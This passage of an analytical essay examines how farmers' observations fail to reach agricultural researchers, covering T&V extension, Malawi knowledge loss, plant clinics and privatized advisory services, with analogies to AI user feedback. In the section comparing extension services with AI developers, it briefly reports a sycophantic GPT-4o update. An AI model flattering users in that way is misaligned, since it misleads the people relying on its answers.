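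Gautam found that the programme had no significant effect on farmers' efficiency or productivity. The first project may have brought some early gains, but they had faded by 1990. Gautam credits the programme with improving the links between research and extension, though only late. But agents met so few farmers that these links could bring researchers little feedback.

By contrast, a 1986 study by Feder and Slade in the Indian state of Haryana found that T&V had raised yields after three years. Anderson and Feder compare this with later studies in Pakistan and Kenya, which covered longer periods and found no significant effect. All of these results could be right. Extension usually achieves most when a new technology is just starting to spread, so an early study may measure a gain that later fades. Agents also kept to the timetable better in some places than in Kenya. *The Training and Visit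 Extension System*, an analysis of how T&V operated, reports that agents regularly visited 85 per cent of contact farmers.

Changes in yields are hard to attribute to an extension reform because, as Howell (1988) points out in *Training and Visit Extension in Practice*, prices may change or new varieties appear at the same time. Attributing a gain to T&V's particular way of managing agents is harder still. Yields also mostly show whether good advice reached farmers. Haryana's farmers could have harvested more wheat without researchers learning anything from them, so the Kenyan figures on contact are better evidence about feedback than either set of yield results.

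### Where the reports stopped

Agents mostly met the wrong farmers for this purpose. According to Anderson and Feder, agents prefer farmers who have larger farms, are better off and are more innovative, because these farmers can offer payment in kind and are more likely to get good results. These farmers also seek agents out because they can make more use of information. Benor and Harrison's warning about progressive farmers evidently did not prevent this. Purcell and Anderson found that contact farmers had more resources than most of the people they were supposed to influence. Many projects switched to contact groups but did not make sure that each group's members had similar resources.

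In Kenya, extra staff reduced some of the older biases against women, young farmers and remote areas, but new biases then appeared in favour of educated farmers and more productive districts.

This kind of selection distorts feedback as well as reducing it. Suppose a fertilizer package makes money on good soil but loses it on poor soil. An agent who mainly visits farms with good soil will hear that the package works and will honestly report that to the specialists. Researchers would be better off with no report, because they would know they were guessing.

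Agents also had little reason to pass on bad news. Managers couldn't easily tell whether an agent's advice had helped, because harvests also depend on weather, prices and credit. So they counted what they could, such as visits, and T&V made this easier by fixing where each agent should be each day. Benor and Harrison recommend checking on agents by asking farmers for the agent's name, the day of the visit and three or four of the current recommendations. If the farmers know the answers and some results are visible in the fields, the agent is doing the main part of the job. An agent could pass this check every fortnight without ever reporting a farmer's problem. Supervisors could look for problems in the agent's diary, but an empty column might mean that farmers had no problems or that the agent hadn't asked.

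Even when reports reached researchers, the researchers had other priorities. Research and extension often competed for the same budget. Researchers usually had more education, independence and status than extension staff, and Anderson and Feder write that the resulting tension discouraged feedback in both directions. Research institutes also gained their standing from recognition by other scientists, and a weed that ruins one district's maize may matter enormously there without making an interesting paper.

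Farmers were the only people who could easily see whether extension was any good, but they had no say over an agent's pay or a researcher's budget. Senior managers answered to politicians, mainly for the money they spent and the staff they employed. Gautam attributes much of the Kenyan service's unresponsiveness to poor incentives and the lack of any formal way for farmers to be heard.

It is hard to say which of these causes mattered most, because the World Bank introduced T&V as a fairly uniform package and there are few cases in which one part changed while the rest stayed the same. But the causes act at different points between farmers and researchers, which matters to anyone trying to help farmers' observations reach research.

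### What gets lost on the way down

Researchers have measured information loss in the other direction, from scientists to farmers. In *Selective attention and information loss in the lab-to-farm knowledge chain*, Niu and Ragasa (2018) studied this loss in Malawi for pit planting, a technique in which farmers sow in pits that they dig to set dimensions. Pit planting takes a lot of labour but little money, so lack of credit is less likely to explain why farmers don't use it.

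Niu and Ragasa used surveys from 2016 and 2017 in which extension agents, lead farmers (Malawi's version of contact farmers) and other farmers who had heard of the technique answered the same six questions. The questions covered the pits' diameter, depth, spacing and layout, whether to use fertilizer, and which kind. Scientists supplied the range of correct answers. Niu and Ragasa then matched agents and farmers from the same areas and compared their scores.

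| Group | Average correct answers out of six |
|---|---|
| Extension agents | 4.35 |
| Lead farmers | 3.79 |
| Other farmers | 3.69 |

Assuming the scientists knew all six answers, the largest loss of knowledge was between them and the extension agents, who missed 1.65 answers on average. No agent got all six right. Lead farmers knew 0.56 fewer answers than agents, and the gap between lead farmers and their neighbours was too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier version by Niu and Ragasa (2017) placed most of the loss between agents and lead farmers, while the later version adds the link between researchers and agents.

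Niu and Ragasa suggest that selective attention is part of the explanation. Attending to every detail takes effort, so learners skip the ones they think don't matter and then never notice the evidence that would correct them. Advice from government agents was associated with better knowledge of the distance between pits, but not of the other five details. People most often ignored the diameter and the layout. Agents may also have failed to stress every detail when they taught.

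The scores come from a single point in time, so they can't show when a detail dropped out or whether a farmer learned it from someone else. Any departure from the scientists' answer also counts as a loss, so a farmer who had deliberately changed the spacing to suit a sloping field would score lower. Niu and Ragasa checked whether answers clustered by area, as they might if whole communities had adapted the method, and found no distinct pattern in 261 of 268 areas. That makes shared local adaptation unlikely, though individual farmers may still have had good reasons for what they did.

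The study measures only how well information passes from scientists to farmers. The scientists were there to supply correct answers, and nobody tested what they had learned from farmers. For a study of feedback, the farmer with the sloping field would be the most interesting person in the sample. This is conjecture, but selective attention might well affect what reaches scientists too, since an agent who thinks pit diameter is unimportant probably won't report trouble with it.

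### How small losses multiply

A farmer's observation has to go through several people before it can influence research, and any of them can fail to pass it on. Each person passes on some fraction of the observations they receive, and the share that gets through is the product of those fractions.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study. Imagine 10,000 failures of a recommended technology on farms:

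| Link | Chance of passing | Failures still in the chain | Final total if this link never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer notices the failure | 0.5 | 5,000 | 120 |
| The farmer blames the right cause | 0.6 | 3,000 | 100 |
| The farmer tells an agent | 0.2 | 600 | 300 |
| The agent records it | 0.5 | 300 | 120 |
| Someone forwards the record | 0.4 | 120 | 150 |
| Someone able to act reads it | 0.5 | 60 | 120 |

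*0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.006, or 60 failures in 10,000*

More than 99 per cent of the failures in this example never reach anyone who could act on them, even though no link is extremely bad and half of the links work half the time.

Because the chances multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the total to 120. But no chance can exceed 1, so the smallest has the most room for improvement. Raising the farmer's chance of blaming the right cause from 0.6 to 1 would bring the total only to 100. If every farmer who had correctly identified a failure told an agent, the total would rise to 300.

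At the last link, someone able to act has to read the reports. If nobody does, the 120 forwarded reports achieve nothing, and perfecting the first five links would only raise the number of unread reports to 10,000. In practice, farmers would probably also tell agents about fewer problems, because they have little reason to keep doing so if they never see a result.

T&V's diary and Friday meetings were mainly attempts to improve recording and forwarding, the fourth and fifth links in the chain. The third link stayed weak because Kenya's farmers seldom saw an agent, and the sixth stayed weak because of researchers' status and incentives. A large investment in recording and forwarding could therefore produce very little.

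In practice, the links affect one another, but the calculation treats them as independent. If twice as many farmers came forward, a busy agent might write down a smaller share of what they said.

It also follows each failure separately, but many farmers may meet the same one. If 100 farmers each have a 0.006 chance of getting a report through, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent. Reports of common failures are therefore much more likely to get through than reports of rare ones. But the chances are not independent when all 100 farmers depend on one agent, because none of their reports will get through if that agent forwards nothing.

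A researcher who receives 60 reports cannot work out that there were 10,000 failures without knowing the chance that a report is passed on at each link. Regulators who try to estimate damage from complaint counts have the same problem.

### Which causes also appear at AI developers?

The bias towards well-placed users has a partly documented counterpart in AI. Programmers can supply reproducible examples, like those that helped Anthropic trace the Claude Code faults, more easily than most users can, and most of the developer reporting channels described earlier favour security specialists even more strongly. This makes other users' reports less likely to arrive in a usable form, although it does not prove that developers neglect them once they arrive.

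In another documented case, OpenAI gave good numbers more weight than a warning that was harder to measure when it launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Extension managers similarly relied on visits because they could count them, although they were judging staff and OpenAI was judging a model. Developers may also judge their support staff by the number of complaints they close, which could discourage staff from passing on difficult ones, but this is conjecture.

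Status might keep users' reports from AI researchers. A researcher may gain more from a new capability than from fixing a teacher's lesson plans, or engineers may take customer support less seriously than their own tests. Showing this would require evidence about how developers promote people and what happens to reports inside the company. The well-known cases are slight evidence against it, because staff did make changes once they understood the fault. But those failures had drawn a great many complaints, and staff might respond differently to a failure that drew few.

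Farmers' lack of power over the extension service is the explanation that applies least well to AI users. People who pay for an AI product can cancel, as some heavy users of Claude Code did, although that doesn't show that the cancellations prompted the fixes. But a nurse whose hospital chose the software can't cancel it, and neither can the patient whose record it summarised, so their position is closer to that of the Kenyan farmers.

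## What does an extension agent add to a farmer's report?

Suppose a farmer shows an extension agent damaged tomato leaves and says an insecticide has stopped working. The complaint could have several explanations, and each calls for a different person to act.

| What the agent finds | Who can act on it |
|---|---|
| A fungus caused the damage, and insecticides don't kill fungi | The farmer, with better advice |
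| The farmer used too little or sprayed too late | The farmer, and perhaps whoever wrote the label |
| The bottle contained a counterfeit | The authority that polices farm chemicals |
| Insects survive the correct dose on several farms | Researchers, the manufacturer and the regulator |

To find the explanation and get something done about it, the agent has six jobs:

1. Diagnose the cause. Tunnels inside the leaf suggest the larvae of a leaf miner, for example, while dark, wet patches suggest blight.
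2. Rule out misuse by asking what the farmer bought, how much went into the sprayer, and when.
3. Compare the case with other farms. If the same product worked for the neighbours, it is probably not at fault.
4. Record the case in the form that other agents use, so that someone can count similar cases.
5. Send it to the right expert, with a plant sample if the diagnosis is uncertain.
6. Tell the farmer what came of it.

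Most complaints will turn out to have a local explanation, and an extension agent helps researchers by filtering those out. Anthropic could have used this kind of filtering when the Claude Code complaints began.

### Getting the case to a researcher

An agent may do the first four jobs well and still have nobody to send the case to. To remedy this, Swanson proposes changing both the organisations and how their staff work.

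One organisational change is a liaison post, which makes a particular person responsible for communication between research and extension. Another is a permanent joint committee, which Swanson thinks needs regular meetings, members senior enough to carry out its decisions, a mandate limited to coordination, and visible support from top managers. Farmers would have their own advisory committees. Farmers' groups in each district would elect members for two or three years, the district committee would elect someone to the provincial committee, and so on up to the national level. Swanson warns that these committees would lose much of their value if a director chose the members instead.

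Managers can change working practices by having researchers and specialists run trials together on farmers' land, housing a research team in a district extension office, or posting specialists to an experiment station. All of this needs travel money, which most research and extension organisations are short of because they spend too much of their budget on salaries. Swanson suggests reserving 35 per cent of the budget for operating costs.

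These proposals are sensible, but there is little evidence for them. In 1987 the International Service for National Agricultural Research, which advised governments of developing countries, began a four-year study of such links because earlier attempts to improve them had disappointed. In *A Conceptual Framework for Studying the Links between Agricultural Research and Technology*, Kaimowitz, Snyder and Engel (1989) set out hypotheses to examine through case studies in several countries. They describe the existing literature as "largely prescriptive" and conclude that no general set of recommendations suits every case. They add that in some places poor links are not the main problem. Swanson sat on the study's advisory board, so these two sources are not fully independent.

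| Arrangement | Evidence that it improves feedback |
|---|---|
| Joint field trials | Indirect: projects in Thailand and Mexico that emphasised farmers' participation had very good results overall |
| Reserved time and money | Discouraging: T&V reserved a third of specialists' time for contact with research, but links stayed weak |
| Standing committees of officials | Discouraging, also from T&V |
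| Committees of elected farmers | Swanson recommends them without reporting results |
| Liaison posts | Swanson recommends them without reporting results |
| Extension inside universities | Long use in the United States, which is weak evidence for other countries |

T&V was an imperfect test of committees and reserved time, because a rule that reserves time for research doesn't guarantee that anyone spends it on research.

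American extension agents can often send a puzzling leaf to a laboratory at their own institution, because the National Plant Diagnostic Network has laboratories in all 50 states, most of them at the land-grant universities that also run extension. But these laboratories have few trained staff, and *Citizen science in plant disease surveillance* (2026) examines whether volunteers could help them find diseases earlier. In its survey, 153 of 230 people said they would share sightings with researchers, and six said they would not. About three-quarters of the respondents were extension professionals or Master Gardener volunteers, so they were unusually keen and knowledgeable. Even so, some wanted a professional to confirm what they had seen.

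### How a plant clinic works

Plant clinics are perhaps the clearest modern attempt to combine an agent's six jobs in one service. CABI, an international non-profit organisation, has helped set them up since 2003 and has run them through a programme called Plantwise since 2011. A "plant doctor", usually an extension agent with extra training, sits at a table in a market or another public place every week or fortnight. Farmers bring samples of any crop with any problem. By 2020, the programme had trained more than 13,000 plant doctors and established more than 5,000 clinics, according to *The Plant Clinic Network in the Plantwise Programme in Africa* (Otieno, 2022).

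Plant doctors' training has two short modules, one on recognising problems from symptoms and one on giving advice. *Tools for pest and disease management by stakeholders* (Otieno, Ochilo and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail the form that the plant doctor fills in at each consultation. The form records the farmer's name, the crop, roughly how much land the farmer planted and how much of it the problem affects, the diagnosis and the advice. The farmer takes away a copy as a prescription, and the data from the other copy go into a central database.

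Staff then correct spelling and typing errors so that one pest does not appear under several names. In some countries, experts also judge whether the diagnosis and advice in each record are sound. Supervisors discuss the results with plant doctors and use them to plan training. Records from some countries showed advisers recommending pesticides that international conventions now restrict, and Plantwise worked with national institutions to reduce such recommendations.

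Each country's institutions own its records and decide who may see them, partly to protect farmers' privacy and partly because a record of a new pest can affect the country's exports. A government might therefore want to withhold such a record just when its neighbours most need it. Otieno warns that pest databases can support decisions only if data policies do not restrict sharing unnecessarily.

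*Using a plant health system framework to assess plant clinic performance* (Danielsen and Matsiko, 2016) examined plant clinics in 12 districts of Uganda between July 2010 and September 2011. The clinics received 2,578 queries about 53 crops. Experts checked 1,648 diagnoses for the ten most common crops, accepting 26 per cent fully and 48.5 per cent partly, and rejecting 25.5 per cent.

The experts judged written records and did not see the plants. They rejected 71 per cent of one organisation's diagnoses because many of its records did not describe the symptoms. Some of those diagnoses may have been right, but a researcher could not have used them. In eastern Uganda, three clinic operations scored low largely because of problems diagnosing orange leaf miner, the region's main pest. If several plant doctors make the same mistake, their records will match, and comparing farms will make the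 mistake look more convincing.

The clinics sent only about seven samples to experts in 14 months, although Uganda's agriculture ministry and Makerere University had both offered to test them, the university for free. A senior ministry official said that plant doctors did not know how to send samples, and the ministry was considering using post buses. The ministry had also trained 40 inspectors to support the clinics and carry samples, but none had been in contact with a clinic. By the end of the study there was still no system for analysing and using the clinics' records.

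These were early clinics in a country reorganising its extension service. Danielsen, Matsiko and Kjær, in *Implementing plant clinics in the maelstrom of policy reform* (2014), write that the clinics "fell through the cracks of extension and disease control", because they served both purposes and it was unclear who was in charge.

### What tablets changed

*Using ICT to Strengthen Agricultural Extension Systems for Plant Health* (Wright, Ochilo and colleagues, 2016) followed 60 Kenyan plant doctors who used tablets in a pilot that began in March 2014. Records took an average of 105 days to reach the database on paper forms and 24 days with tablets. Wright and colleagues expected a later software change to cut this to two days.

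Reviewers also gave their highest quality score to 16 per cent more of the recommendations that plant doctors wrote on tablets than of those written on paper forms. The tablet recommendations were longer too, partly because plant doctors could copy text from Plantwise's fact sheets. Copying makes advice more reliable when the diagnosis is right, but copied text reveals little about the particular farm. Tablets may not explain the whole difference between tablet and paper recommendations, because the first five clinics to get tablets were chosen partly for being busy and near CABI's Nairobi office, while the paper forms came from clinics across Kenya.

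In February 2017, 65 plant doctors in Malawi began using tablets paid for by CHAP, a British crop-protection company. According to CHAP's *International partnership results in real benefits for farmers*, some of them submitted over 50 more records each in the following year, and the records arrived faster and contained fewer errors. CHAP funded the project it is reporting on, and the figure covers only some of the plant doctors.

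The records were cleaner partly because plant doctors could choose from lists instead of typing. A list is useful for counting familiar problems, but it can't include a pest that is still unknown. Photographs can help with those pests. The app lets plant doctors attach them to a record, as CGIAR's *Demand-driven plant health advisory services to farmers* explains, and experts can use them to check the diagnosis. Plant doctors also send difficult cases to national chat groups, where CABI staff and other experts can reply. Some cases go on to CABI's diagnostic team, according to a post on the PlantwisePlus Blog.

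Tablets did not permanently solve the problems at Malawi's plant clinics. Banda, Kadzamira and Phiri (2025) interviewed five plant doctors, mostly by telephone, for *Plant Clinics for Improved Plant Health Systems*. The plant doctors valued the clinics for strengthening local extension. They are government agents who generally live near the farmers they serve, so they are often the first people farmers ask for help. But too few agents had the training, and those who did often lacked transport to visit fields, a working smartphone or money for mobile data. Experts in the chat groups did not always answer promptly. Eight years after the tablets arrived, some clinic records were out of date, and others were on paper and hard to transfer to the database.

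Five interviews cannot show how common these problems are. Banda and colleagues then discussed the findings with five experts, all of whom supported the clinics. Two of the three authors work or used to work for CABI. None of these people had an obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulties, so the complaints are probably more reliable than the praise.

### Did clinics find new pests first?

A service that examines sick plants every week should notice new pests early. Fall armyworm, a caterpillar that damages maize, reached Africa in 2016, and the clinic records compiled by Otieno and colleagues clearly show its arrival.

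| Share of maize queries about fall armyworm | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 0% | 14% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Kenya | 0% | 0% | 50% | 65% | 54% |
| Malawi | 0% | 1% | 66% | 88% | 83% |
| Zambia | 0% | 15% | 66% | 53% | 93% |

These figures show how quickly the caterpillar came to dominate farmers' questions, but not who first identified it. Plant doctors can count a pest by name only after someone has told them what it is.

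Otieno and colleagues credit clinics with "contributing to" the detection of maize lethal necrosis disease, fall armyworm and the tomato leaf miner *Tuta absoluta* in Africa. A year later, Otieno listed the same three among the pests that Africa had detected too late. Both can be true, since clinics may have helped to confirm or map pests that were already well established.

The best case for a first detection comes from Sri Lanka, where a plant doctor posted photographs of an unidentified insect in a chat group. Experts identified it as banana skipper, a threat to the country's banana industry, and the post led to a national response. Otieno and colleagues write that tablets have cut the time between a farmer's query and the authorities' response from two months to less than a day in some cases, and that this helped Sri Lanka avoid serious economic damage. The account comes from CABI and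 does not rule out an earlier detection in the country.

In Sri Lanka, the useful message was a photograph in a chat group, where somebody could answer it immediately. Otieno and colleagues acknowledge that new pests still require expert help and often a laboratory, and that countries do not yet widely use the database for decisions such as whether to invest in pest control.

### Ethiopia's automatic alerts

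Ethiopia is trying to make it harder for officials to overlook reports. *Inclusive agricultural transformation*, from the research organisation Alliance Bioversity International - CIAT, describes a pilot system there that combines a mobile app with monthly district meetings of farmers, agents, researchers, suppliers and local officials. The Alliance leads the pilot, which began in three districts in 2023 and had grown to ten by 2025.

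Farmers and agents use the app to report pests, shortages of fertilizer and similar problems, along with their location. The reports appear on a dashboard at the agriculture ministry. When they reach a set threshold, the system automatically alerts district, regional or national authorities. Problems that cannot be solved at the monthly meetings go to higher levels of government.

The Alliance does not give the thresholds, and choosing one is difficult. Suppose a pest has reached 100 farms and the system sends an alert after five reports. If each farmer independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting, the chance of an alert is about 98 per cent. If each has a 2 per cent chance, the chance of an alert falls to about 5 per cent. The same outbreak could set off an alert in one district and go unnoticed in another where fewer people use the app. A threshold of one report would catch many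 more outbreaks, but every mistaken report would trigger an alert. An agent can avoid some of this trade-off by visiting a farm after a single worrying report.

The Alliance and its partners have trained 158 district experts, 110 agents and 110 farmers to use the app. In Wolmera district, the users are still mainly experts. A farmer in Doyogena district used the app to urgently request herbicide during a severe weed problem, and received no response from the government or dealers. A request from a single farm may never reach a threshold, however urgent it is. The Alliance concludes that digital tools are not enough without a reliable way of responding.

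The Alliance also reports that some problems, such as getting lime for acidic soils, now take less time to solve. It attributes this mainly to the regular meetings, and partly to the app and group messaging. It gives no response times, so it is hard to tell how much faster the system has become or which part of it caused the improvement.

### What can go wrong with an agent in the middle

An agent costs money and has other work. More than half of the clinic staff and coordinators Danielsen and Matsiko surveyed in Uganda said competing duties and a shortage of plant doctors made it hard to open regularly. Some clinics opened 1.5 to 5.5 hours late, and farmers sometimes gave up and left. Nearly half of the 86 people trained since 2006 no longer worked with the clinics. Plant doctors complained of small or irregular allowances, and some paid for their own transport and materials. Two of the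 organisations that ran clinics cut them back sharply when a CABI grant ran out.

In CGIAR's account, a CABI data manager acknowledges that new plant doctors often concentrate on filling in the form instead of engaging with the farmer. This is a problem because a farmer's offhand remark about an unusual smell from the bottle might be the best clue to a counterfeit.

Some plant doctors could also have a financial reason to give a particular diagnosis. Ugandan farmers wanted to buy treatments at the clinic, and selling reliable products there would have helped them because counterfeits were common elsewhere. One organisation tried a clinic whose plant doctor was also a certified dealer. Danielsen and Matsiko warn that commercial interests could bias the advice and eventually destroy farmers' trust. Such interests could also bias feedback, since a plant doctor who earns money from an insecticide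 has a reason to blame its failure on the farmer's spraying.

Even honest agents make mistakes. *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* reports a test in which people identified diseases and mite damage from cassava leaves. Researchers trained on cassava pests scored 86 per cent, almost twice the score of trained extension officers. Researchers without that training scored 21 per cent, so scientific education did not make up for a lack of knowledge of the crop. An agent who covers every crop in a district will have gaps in their knowledge.

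Clinics also reach only some farmers. About a third of clients in Danielsen and Matsiko's study were women, but at one operation only 12 per cent were. Karubanga, Matsiko and Danielsen (2017), in *Access and coverage*, found that most users of five market clinics in Uganda were middle-aged men.

Finally, people in the middle can hold back information. A senior Ugandan official told Danielsen and Matsiko that colleagues had to outgrow the idea that "by keeping information to ourselves we are better than others". Summaries can also leave out bad news. A 2025 post on the PlantwisePlus Blog says the Malawi interviews showed that clinics improved local services and became part of the national system, but it omits the slow experts and the records stuck on paper. It also attributes a finding about farmers' improved skills to the plant doctors, although Banda and colleagues had taken it from earlier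 studies. This may have been unintentional, but a manager who read only the post would not know what the plant doctors needed.

### Who does this work for AI?

Suppose the nurse in the earlier example reports that the AI tool left a drug out of a summary. Somebody has to check the patient's chart to see whether the tool had access to the drug's name. They also have to find out whether the nurse asked for a full summary, whether the hospital had set the tool to write short ones, and whether the same thing has happened elsewhere. The report then has to reach the developer, and the nurse should hear the result.

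Several people could do parts of this. The entries below are inferences from each role's position, not findings from a study.

| Job | Support staff | Engineer placed with a customer | Hospital safety officer | Disclosure coordinator | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the cause | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Rule out misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rarely |
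| Compare with other places | Among complaints received | Within one customer | Within one hospital | Among reports received | Within one developer |
| Record in a common form | The company's own | Perhaps informally | The hospital's own | Yes | No |
| Send to the right expert | Inside the company | Inside the company | If they know whom to contact | Yes | Inside the company |
| Tell the observer | Often | Yes | Sometimes | Often | No |

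Support staff can ask what the nurse typed and explain a setting, but they usually can't see the patient's chart. They are like an extension agent who advises by phone and never visits the farm.

An engineer the developer places with a large customer comes closest to an extension agent. The engineer can watch the tool in use, talk to the nurse and call a colleague who can change the product. But few customers are large enough to justify one. The engineer's employer also wants to keep the contract, which might discourage open discussion of failures, much as sales could influence a plant doctor.

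A hospital safety officer, who investigates errors and near misses, can read the chart and interview the staff. The officer is therefore better placed than the developer to find out that the drug is missing from the summary and whether the patient was harmed. But the officer sees only one hospital and may not know which model the tool uses.

Disclosure coordinators, such as the CERT Coordination Center, know how to find the right recipient and record reports in a standard format. But the center accepts only vulnerability reports, so it would not take the nurse's. FLARE-AI would, but it is a form, and submitting it doesn't send anyone to look at the chart.

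Since late 2026, outside evaluators have also worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Unlike the others, they could check whether the developer acts on the reports it receives. Outside scrutiny has already helped once, when Anthropic found its fourth security incident while preparing transcripts to share with METR. But these evaluators study the developer, not the hospital. Their closest equivalent in farming is Swanson's specialist posted to an experiment station, who depends on agents to bring in problems from the field, and the nurse has no such agent.

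The largest gap in the table is comparison between hospitals. A developer may have records of similar summaries from hundreds of hospitals, depending on its contracts and privacy rules, but it usually lacks the charts that would show what the summaries left out. Each safety officer has the charts for one hospital. Somebody would have to compare the summaries with the charts from many hospitals to find out whether the tool regularly leaves out the same drug, and none of these five roles includes that job.

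People who use a chatbot at home have to diagnose the failure and rule out their own mistakes largely by themselves.

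## What happened to feedback when extension was privatized?

From the mid-1980s, governments in many countries began to charge for extension, contract it out or sell it. Farmers who paid for advice could stop paying, a power they had lacked under T&V. Advisers probably listened to farmers more as a result, but observers in New Zealand reported that researchers heard less.

### Five things called privatization

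Rivera and Cary think the word "privatization" is misleading for most of these reforms, because governments usually still owned the service or paid part of its cost.

| Form | Who pays | Who advises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Farmers, often for only part of the cost | Public advisers | England and Wales from 1986 |
| Vouchers | Government, through vouchers that farmers spend | Private advisers | Chile |
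| Contracts | Government | Private companies | Honduras from 1999 |
| Transfer to farmers' associations | Farmers and government | A service that farmers help to govern | The Netherlands from 1990 |
| Sale | The firm's clients, sometimes including government | A private firm | England and Wales from 1997 |

The form matters because it decides whom the adviser has to please. A chapter in Rivera and Alex's *Privatization of Extension Systems* (2004) describes the Honduran contracts in detail. Private companies advised small farmers on steep land. A company and a village agreed on a plan for the year, such as planting 800 metres of grass barriers against erosion, and the government paid the company about $216 per family for carrying it out. Every three months a specialist visited two of a project's eight villages, chosen at random, and scored the company's work. Physical measurements made up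 60 per cent of the score, interviews with the company's technicians 24 per cent, and interviews with farmers 16 per cent.

That was better than counting visits, as T&V did, because somebody measured the barriers and asked farmers what they thought. But the company was paid to complete the plan. If its technicians learned that the grass died on a certain soil, the scoring gave them no reward for telling a researcher, and they might have lost marks for the missing barrier.

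### New Zealand

The advisory service of New Zealand's Ministry of Agriculture and Fisheries gradually became a consultancy. It began to charge commercial fees, put its staff on commission, and took the name MAF Consulting and later Agriculture New Zealand. By the end of 1994 it covered its own costs and the government had offered it for sale. *The Invisible Frontier* (Rivera, 2001) lists New Zealand among the few countries that had by then fully transferred ownership.

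In 1994 the agency had about half as many advisers as at its peak in 1987. Some who left had started their own businesses, and the number of private farm and horticultural consultants roughly doubled, so farmers who could afford advice could still get it. Rivera and Cary write that most people seem to have accepted the changes readily.

The evidence on feedback comes from a 1993 conference paper by A. B. Walker, which Rivera and Cary summarise. Organisations appeared to be dealing with each other less, scientists were getting less feedback from farmers, and less information was reaching farmers, especially poorer ones and those whose farms performed badly.

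Walker's report is the most direct evidence on feedback in the three national cases, but it is weak. Rivera and Cary say nobody had formally assessed the changes, so Walker was reporting an observation, not comparing how many problems reached scientists before and after. New Zealand was also reorganising its research agencies at the time, so scientists may have heard less from farmers because their employers had changed.

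The agency's funding after the reform suggests a cause, though. The government still paid it for "rural intelligence", meaning news from the countryside that officials could use in making policy. Research bodies also paid it for projects that carried their findings to farmers, but those contracts don't seem to have covered reporting farmers' observations back to the scientists.

More than twenty years later, New Zealand's advisory organisations still had few connections with one another, according to *Governance dynamics and the quest for coordination in pluralistic agricultural advisory systems*, a 2017 editorial that introduces studies from five countries. Public and private bodies had to create a special network to agree on what to tell dairy farmers whose pastures were not lasting. The network helped them agree, but they still found it hard to work together and to decide who should invest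 what. This fits Walker's account, but the editorial does not measure what scientists heard from farmers.

### The Netherlands

Dutch extension had an unusually good reputation for connecting people. According to *Netwerken als levend weefsel*, a study of Dutch agricultural networks, it linked farmers, researchers, teachers, industry and policy makers, and one ministry governed research, extension and education.

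In 1990 the government transferred about half of the service to farmers' associations. To maintain links with research, the ministry kept the staff who connected researchers with the newly independent advisers and paid for new arrangements that brought subject-matter specialists into advisory teams. Farmers' organisations and the government had equal representation on the board. Farmers would eventually pay half the cost through subscriptions and charges, and the full price of individual analyses.

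Two years later, R. Q. Huang presented a paper on the organisations that advised greenhouse vegetable growers in the Westland district. According to Rivera and Cary's summary, the organisations cooperated less closely than before. Tensions seemed to be growing between advisers and clients, and growers who used to share information at study-group meetings had become more reluctant to do so.

If growers stop talking at these meetings, both learning and feedback suffer. An adviser who hears about a problem from one client in private may reasonably suspect that the client caused it, but hearing five growers describe the same problem in one evening is good reason to suspect the product.

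But fees may not be what made the growers more secretive. Weltagrarbericht's *Changes in the Organization and Institutions of AKST*, part of an international assessment of agricultural knowledge, describes farmers as increasingly unwilling to share knowledge with their peers, in order to keep a competitive advantage. Greenhouse growers sell similar vegetables in the same markets, so they might have become more secretive under a free service too. Huang's evidence also comes from one sector in one district, soon after a disruptive change.

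The Dutch government later paid again for some of the work of connecting farmers with advisers. *Matching demand and supply in the Dutch agricultural knowledge infrastructure* examines a scheme that gave farmers vouchers for advice on reducing nutrient pollution. The scheme also checked the quality of the advice and helped farmers work out what to ask for. Giving farmers money for advice was apparently not enough to produce a clear demand.

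### England and Wales

Farmers in England and Wales had free national advice from 1946, when the government wanted more food. Forty years later, they were producing too much, and ministers saw little reason for taxpayers to keep paying. The Agricultural Development and Advisory Service (ADAS) began charging under a 1986 law, with a target of recovering half its costs within five years. It became a semi-independent agency in 1992, and in 1997 the government sold it to its managers, who were backed by venture capital. Chris Garforth tells this history in a chapter of Rivera and Alex's collection.

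While it was an agency, ADAS had annual targets for cost recovery, cost per hour of service, research milestones and customer satisfaction. Garforth's list includes no target for bringing farmers' problems to researchers.

After the sale, ADAS gained corporate clients, including supermarket chains, and lost many individual farmers, particularly small ones who were not used to paying or did not want to. Its customers reported high satisfaction in surveys, but Garforth also reports that many farmers were unhappy with the advice available in general. Both findings can be true because customer surveys leave out farmers who have stopped using the service.

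ADAS kept researchers, laboratories and advisers in one company of about 1,300 staff, so a consultant with a puzzling case could still ask a scientist. This may have protected feedback better than New Zealand's arrangements did. But the company also had a strong incentive to sell what it learned rather than share it. If it did so, other firms' clients would not have benefited.

Five years after the sale, the government was moving back into farm advice. Mad cow disease and then foot-and-mouth disease had shown that it needed to reach farmers quickly, and it worried that they were slow to adopt new technology. It hired private organisations to give particular kinds of advice, paid for short "knowledge transfer initiatives" and set up a new Rural Development Service. In Garforth's account, officials were concerned almost entirely with getting messages out to farmers, so the case is much better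 evidence about who lost access to advice than about what researchers stopped hearing. It may also show why a loss of feedback can go unmeasured, since officials notice when their messages don't reach farmers, but scientists have no way to notice the absence of reports that nobody sent.

### Why advice sells and reports do not

Anderson and Feder sort agricultural information the way economists sort services, by whether the seller can keep it from people who do not pay and whether one person's use leaves less for others. An adviser can easily withhold a fertilizer recommendation for a particular field until the farmer pays. General information, such as market news, is much harder to withhold, so private firms have less reason to supply it.

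Their examples all concern information for farmers, but the same tests apply to reports sent back to researchers. If an adviser reports that a fungicide has stopped working, and the report leads researchers to change their recommendation, every grower benefits, including those who never paid the adviser.

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose an adviser with 40 clients charges 100 euros an hour. When one client's fungicide fails, the adviser spends an hour finding an alternative, and the client pays. Documenting the failure, sending a sample and finding the right researcher would take five more hours, and the adviser would lose 500 euros in fees. Suppose also that one such report in 20 leads to a better recommendation, which would save 5,000 farms 50 euros each.

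*Expected gain to all farms: 0.05 × 50 × 5,000 = 12,500 euros*

*Expected gain to the adviser's own clients: 0.05 × 50 × 40 = 100 euros*

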